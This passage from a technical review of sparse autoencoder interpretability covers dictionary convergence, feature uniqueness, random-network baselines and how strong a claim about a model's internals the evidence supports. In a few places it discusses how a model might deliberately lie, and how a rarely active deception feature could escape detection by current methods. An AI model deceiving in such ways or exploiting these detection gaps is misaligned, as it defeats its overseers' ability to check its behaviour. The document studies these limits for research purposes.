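None of these experiments found a dictionary size beyond which the learned features stayed the same. In GPT-2, the error kept falling up to 98,304 latents, and many latents in the larger dictionaries had no match in the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues came closest to finding stability with nested SAEs of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every test, the scores of these SAEs improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while those of other SAEs often got worse. But steady scores don't show that the latents themselves stayed the same.

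This doesn't prove that dictionaries never converge. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and did not include the very large SAEs some companies have trained. Ordinary SAEs might also keep changing even if the model has a fixed list of features, because sparsity encourages splitting and absorption. The theorem that common features are learned first doesn't apply here, because it excludes features that always accompany another.

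For some concepts, such as the time of day, there may be no dictionary size at which the error stops falling. With one direction active at a time, going from seven directions around a circle to fourteen lowers the error from the 6.5% given earlier to about 1.7%. Each further direction lowers it again, but the larger dictionary only divides the same circle into smaller arcs.

If dictionaries don't converge, choosing a size means choosing how finely to describe the activations, and the best size depends on the task. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to predict properties of texts, such as a review's sentiment, the effect of dictionary size varied by dataset. When they tested whether removing one concept's latents affected other concepts, larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not at every increase in size. They recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand. A nested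 SAE provides several levels of detail at once, but the researcher still has to choose its dictionary sizes, and those sizes determine which features count as broad.

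## What can still be claimed about a model's circuits and features?

Elhage and colleagues, in their work on superposition, hoped that researchers would one day be able to list all of a model's features and go through them one by one. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that such a list might help safety researchers establish claims such as "a model will never lie". These claims cover every possible input, whereas machine learning results are usually averages over a sample. Nobody can try every input, but a complete list of features might be short enough to check. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative.

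The plan works only if features exist, the evidence identifies them uniquely, the list of them is complete, and someone can use the list to reach a conclusion about behaviour in a reasonable time.

Paulo and Belrose think the hope presupposes a unique decomposition into features, but part of it could be fulfilled without one. Suppose two dictionaries both rebuild every activation vector exactly, and someone uses one to prove that the model never outputs a certain sentence. The proof is valid whatever the other dictionary contains. Uniqueness matters more for claims that a model lied. Olah is mainly worried about deliberate failures, and to lie deliberately, a model would have to represent a statement as false while asserting it, not just repeat a mistake from its training data. If one dictionary has an active latent for "this is false" at that moment and an equally good dictionary doesn't,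 we can't tell from the dictionaries whether the model lied.

Completeness is hard to recognise because low reconstruction error doesn't establish it. An SAE with one latent for every activation vector in its training data would have no error on that data but explain nothing.

Checking the list is quick only if one can consider each feature separately. For example, a model might lie only when two features are active together, such as "the truth is unwelcome" and "the user cannot check". A list of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and 733 billion triples. Many searches for small groups of neurons with a joint effect are NP-hard even for a single input.

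### Are there true features to find?

Smith (2024), who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes the most direct challenge to the existence of such a list in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the idea that networks represent features as directions. The weak version says that networks represent many features this way, and he thinks the evidence for it is good. The strong version says that representing features as directions is all that networks do. If the strong version is true and a person can understand each direction's meaning in isolation, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

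Smith's main objection to the strong version, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have tacit knowledge, which it doesn't represent explicitly. A chess program probably contains some representation of the board. But it may have no feature for the rule that knights move in an L-shape, because many small heuristics can together produce only legal knight moves. Even with such a feature, the program would need a process to apply the rule, and that process cannot consist of looking up further rules forever. One reader of the essay suggested that an agent's goals may be tacit too, in which case a complete list of explicit features could omit what a safety researcher most wants to know.

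He also objects to judging each feature by the text that activates it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a simple role, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably call it uninterpretable.

The reader who raised the point about goals also noted that current methods can't tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true but involves features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it had a clear function but didn't fit the model of separate directions, and he cited evidence that one-dimensional features are not enough. The circle of weekdays discussed earlier may be an example, though a sum of a few correlated features can also trace a curve. In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been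 more confident and called the hypothesis wrong.

The best counterargument is that an SAE's failures may be due to the SAE itself. In the synthetic test by Gerasimov and colleagues, the activations contained enough information to recover, at least approximately, the features on which the SAEs had disagreed. Smith himself credits the theory of superposition with correctly predicting that something like an SAE would find interpretable directions.

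Researchers can also change the model so that its features are easier to identify. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tune a language model together with its SAE and push the dictionary's directions towards being perpendicular. The earlier theorems on coherence show that low overlap between these directions makes the sparse code for each activation vector unique. This may be the most promising way to make the original plan work, but the resulting features belong to the modified model. They apply to the original model only as far as the two models compute their answers in the same way, which similar performance doesn't guarantee.

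### Larger units

Another response to unstable latents is to make claims about subspaces instead of single directions. For weekdays on a circle, the data determine the plane but not the axes within it. Let the columns of $D$ be two perpendicular directions of length 1 in that plane. Removing the plane from an activation vector $h$ gives $h - DD^{\mathsf T}h$. If another run learns the same plane with its axes rotated by $R$, its directions are $DR$, and

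$$(DR)(DR)^{\mathsf T} = D R R^{\mathsf T} D^{\mathsf T} = D D^{\mathsf T}.$$

Ablating the plane is therefore the same operation in both runs, but the result of ablating a single direction depends on which direction is removed. If a weekday lies at (1, 0), removing the direction (1, 0) leaves nothing, while removing the direction at 45° leaves $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$.

A claim such as "GPT-2 represents weekdays in this plane" could therefore hold even if no two SAEs share a weekday latent. But the claim is informative only if the subspace is small. The whole activation space is perfectly stable across seeds, and the region that contains GPT-2's unstable latents spreads over 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions. Researchers also have to decide which latents to group, and different grouping rules may give different subspaces.

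### Stricter criteria, or several explanations at once

If many explanations pass the usual tests, researchers can make the tests stricter. Vilas and colleagues use a standard definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism consists of parts, what each part does, and how the parts are organised to produce the phenomenon. A circuit gives only the parts and their connections. Vilas and colleagues want an explanation to also include the function the system computes and the steps by which it does so, with each step assigned to a component. Evidence at one of these levels (function, steps or components) then limits what is plausible at another.

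In work on GPT models, for example, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers, but intervening there did not reliably edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model produces its answer might have led to a more accurate view of what those layers do.

Stricter tests would reject many of the explanations counted earlier, but more than one could still pass. Causal abstraction, for example, requires an algorithm and a network to respond alike to interventions. Almost any algorithm meets this requirement if the alignment map, which links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, is flexible enough, so researchers still have to justify the limits they place on the map.

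One could also accept that several explanations are correct. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian formulation, in terms of positions and velocities, and a Hamiltonian one, in terms of positions and momenta. For ordinary systems, physicists can translate each into the other, and both predict the same motion, so they don't ask which is true. Méloux and colleagues point out that philosophers of science also accept several explanations of one phenomenon when these answer different questions or simplify in different ways. The rival explanations in their experiments answer the same question and simplify in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or its location.

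The three-neuron network from the first section shows a limit of the comparison with physics. On input (1, 1), someone who says that the network relies on neuron $C$ predicts that zeroing $C$ changes the output. Someone who says that it relies on $A$ and $B$ together predicts that zeroing $A$ does. Both predictions are wrong, because $A + B + 2C$ stays at 2 or more in each case. The two accounts cannot be translations of each other, since they lead to different predictions about the same interventions. Both are still true as claims about what is sufficient, and the full sum explains why. In this network, the disagreement came from assuming that a circuit that is sufficient for the output must be the one the network uses.

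Méloux and colleagues also mention a less demanding standard, under which any explanation is acceptable if it predicts behaviour or lets people control it. Paulo and Belrose similarly recommend treating an SAE dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of the features the model really uses. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition. This position fits the evidence on seeds and dictionary sizes very well, but it needs a way to show that a dictionary is useful.

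### What random networks can also achieve

Many researchers judge an SAE by the scores given to automatically generated descriptions of its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether these scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training, and others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

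For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated them. In the larger models, descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance. So the scores depend on something that random weights preserve but that is lost when a token no longer has a consistent vector.

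One possible reason needs only a line of algebra. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of directions with a little noise, $h = Dz + \epsilon$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W h = (W D) z + W \epsilon.$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the sparse code $z$ is the same. An SAE trained on the output could find latents that are active on the same words as before, even though the layer has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random MLPs make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

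They did find a measure that separates trained from random models. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, counted over the examples that activate it most. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token, and about 2.1 if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly responded to one token or a few. Entropy was also high in the control, where the descriptions were useless, which means that high entropy alone isn't a sign of an abstract feature. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is better evidence of something the model learned.

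Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, and a test by Gerasimov and colleagues supports their caution. Nearly all the latents that were stable across seeds disappeared when GPT-2's weights were random. Agreement between seeds can therefore reveal a difference between trained and random models that the description scores do not show.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reverses the experiment by keeping the model trained and making part of the SAE random. On Gemma-2-2B, one baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder weights and trains the decoder and the activation thresholds. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, lets each direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

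The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones. With 160 active latents, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and their descriptions scored 0.88 compared with 0.90. They matched or beat ordinary SAEs on a test of changing one attribute of an object without changing the others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French.

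But these dictionaries aren't really random. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, enough to give it a similarity of about 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to its starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity to that feature of only about 0.1. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, but it can't easily reproduce its directions with another seed. If two runs each turned a latent as far as allowed towards the same feature, from perpendicular starting points, the two latents would have a similarity of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, below the usual threshold of 0.7. So a dictionary can do well on the standard tests even if its directions depend heavily on where they started, as one would expect if dictionaries are useful but not unique.

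The fully frozen baselines are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on most tests. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the attribute test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The exception was predicting a concept from a single latent, where the frozen decoder equalled the ordinary SAE at 0.70. This test uses only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was still trained when the decoder was frozen. With a frozen encoder the score was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. The test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, so some will fit by luck.

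An SAE should therefore have to beat a random version of the component that the test measures. By that standard, the trained SAEs passed the attribute test but were only slightly better than the random version at predicting concepts.

### Sorting claims by the evidence they need

People often use the same words to make claims of very different strength about a model's internals. The table lists five such claims, from least to most demanding.

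| Claim | What threatens it | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This intervention changes the output | The effect may be unspecific, or come from activations that never occur naturally | Comparisons with random interventions of equal size, values taken from other inputs, and unrelated behaviours |
| This direction predicts the behaviour | The model may not use the information, and a large dictionary offers many lucky matches | Accuracy on new kinds of data, compared with random SAEs and random models |
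| This is the circuit | Rival circuits may pass the same tests | A search for rivals with little overlap, and tests with the rest of the network running |
| These are all the features | Dictionaries change with seed and size, and leave part of each activation unexplained | Agreement across seeds, sizes and texts, and recovery of features planted in advance |
| The model has no such feature | The feature may be rare, absorbed, spread over a curve, or tacit | A high recovery rate for planted features of the same kind, or a proof for a stated set of inputs |

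Gemma-2-2B's knowledge of first letters, from the previous section, can serve as a test case for all five. The SAE is the one whose "S" latent does not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead.

Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Barez and colleagues recommend three checks on such a claim. Ablating the latent should remove the behaviour (necessity), activating it alone should produce the behaviour (sufficiency), and its effects should match the concept it supposedly represents (specificity). The "short" latent should fail the specificity check as a detector of "S", because its direction also carries the model's other information about the word. Chanin and colleagues traced the effect on spelling to the "starts with S" component of that direction. Their result concerns a particular vector in a particular model,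 so it stays true even if the next training run produces no such latent.

A linear classifier could also read the first letter from the model's activations, which shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. Olah gives an example from vision, where a layer may have detectors for a dog's snout, fur and eyes but none yet for a dog's head. A classifier trained on that layer will still find a "dog head" direction by adding up the others. With first letters, a classifier could also memorise which vectors belong to which letter, because even a random network gives every token its own vector. Testing it on words it wasn't trained on, and training the same classifier on a random model, would show how much of its accuracy comes from memorising. The ablation experiment supports the stronger claim that the model uses the direction.

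A claim to have found the circuit for first letters depends on the SAE's dictionary. With the SAE above, the circuit for "short" includes the latent for that word, while the circuits for many other words include the general "S" latent. With a nested SAE that avoids absorption, all of these circuits would include the general latent. The model's computation is the same whichever SAE is used, so the difference between the circuits comes from the SAE. One can still make the narrower claim that certain latents of a certain SAE are sufficient for the right answer on certain words, under a stated kind of ablation.

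Finding the correct features would not remove this difficulty entirely. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, superposition also affects the connections between features. Suppose two successive layers each store five features as a regular pentagon, with directions $w_1, \dots, w_5$ and $v_1, \dots, v_5$, and the weights between them only copy feature 1, so that $M = v_1 w_1^{\mathsf T}$. The apparent weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

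$$v_j^{\mathsf T} M w_i = (v_j \cdot v_1)(w_1 \cdot w_i).$$

For $i = j = 1$ this is 1, as intended. But the other dot products are 0.31 or −0.81, so none of the remaining 24 weights is zero, and some are as large as 0.65 or −0.81. A circuit drawn from these weights would show connections between all the features, although the layer does only one thing. The extra weights can still affect the output when several features are active. Finding out which of them matter requires interventions on inputs that actually occur.

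Researchers can't claim that this SAE lists every feature relevant to spelling. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and dictionaries for other models kept changing as the dictionaries' size increased. Agreement across seeds and sizes would make the claim more credible, but all the dictionaries could still miss the same rare feature. To measure how often that happens, researchers need features they already know are in the model, for instance because they trained it to have them.

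The silence of the "S" latent on "short" also shows why claims of absence are the hardest to support. Anyone who relied on that latent would conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "short", which is false. More generally, the value of not finding a feature depends on how often the method finds features that exist. In the synthetic test of *Sanity Checks* with features of varying frequency, the best type of SAE recovered 43% of them. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model does or doesn't have a certain feature, and an SAE with that recovery rate and no false alarms fails to find it. The probability that the feature exists falls only to

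$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.57}{0.5 \times 0.57 + 0.5} \approx 0.36.$$

With a recovery rate of 8%, typical of the other types, it falls to 0.48.

Those rates are averages, and the features that the SAEs missed were mostly rare. *Sanity Checks* trained its Gemma SAEs on 500 million tokens. If each token independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of activating a feature, there is a 61% chance that the feature is never active in a sample of that size. A feature that is active only when a model has an unusual opportunity to deceive someone might not occur in ordinary text at all. To claim that a model has no such feature, researchers would need to plant similar features in similar models, activated by equally rare situations, and show that their method nearly always finds them without any information about what they are. Even then, a planted feature might be easier to find than one that arose during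 ordinary training.
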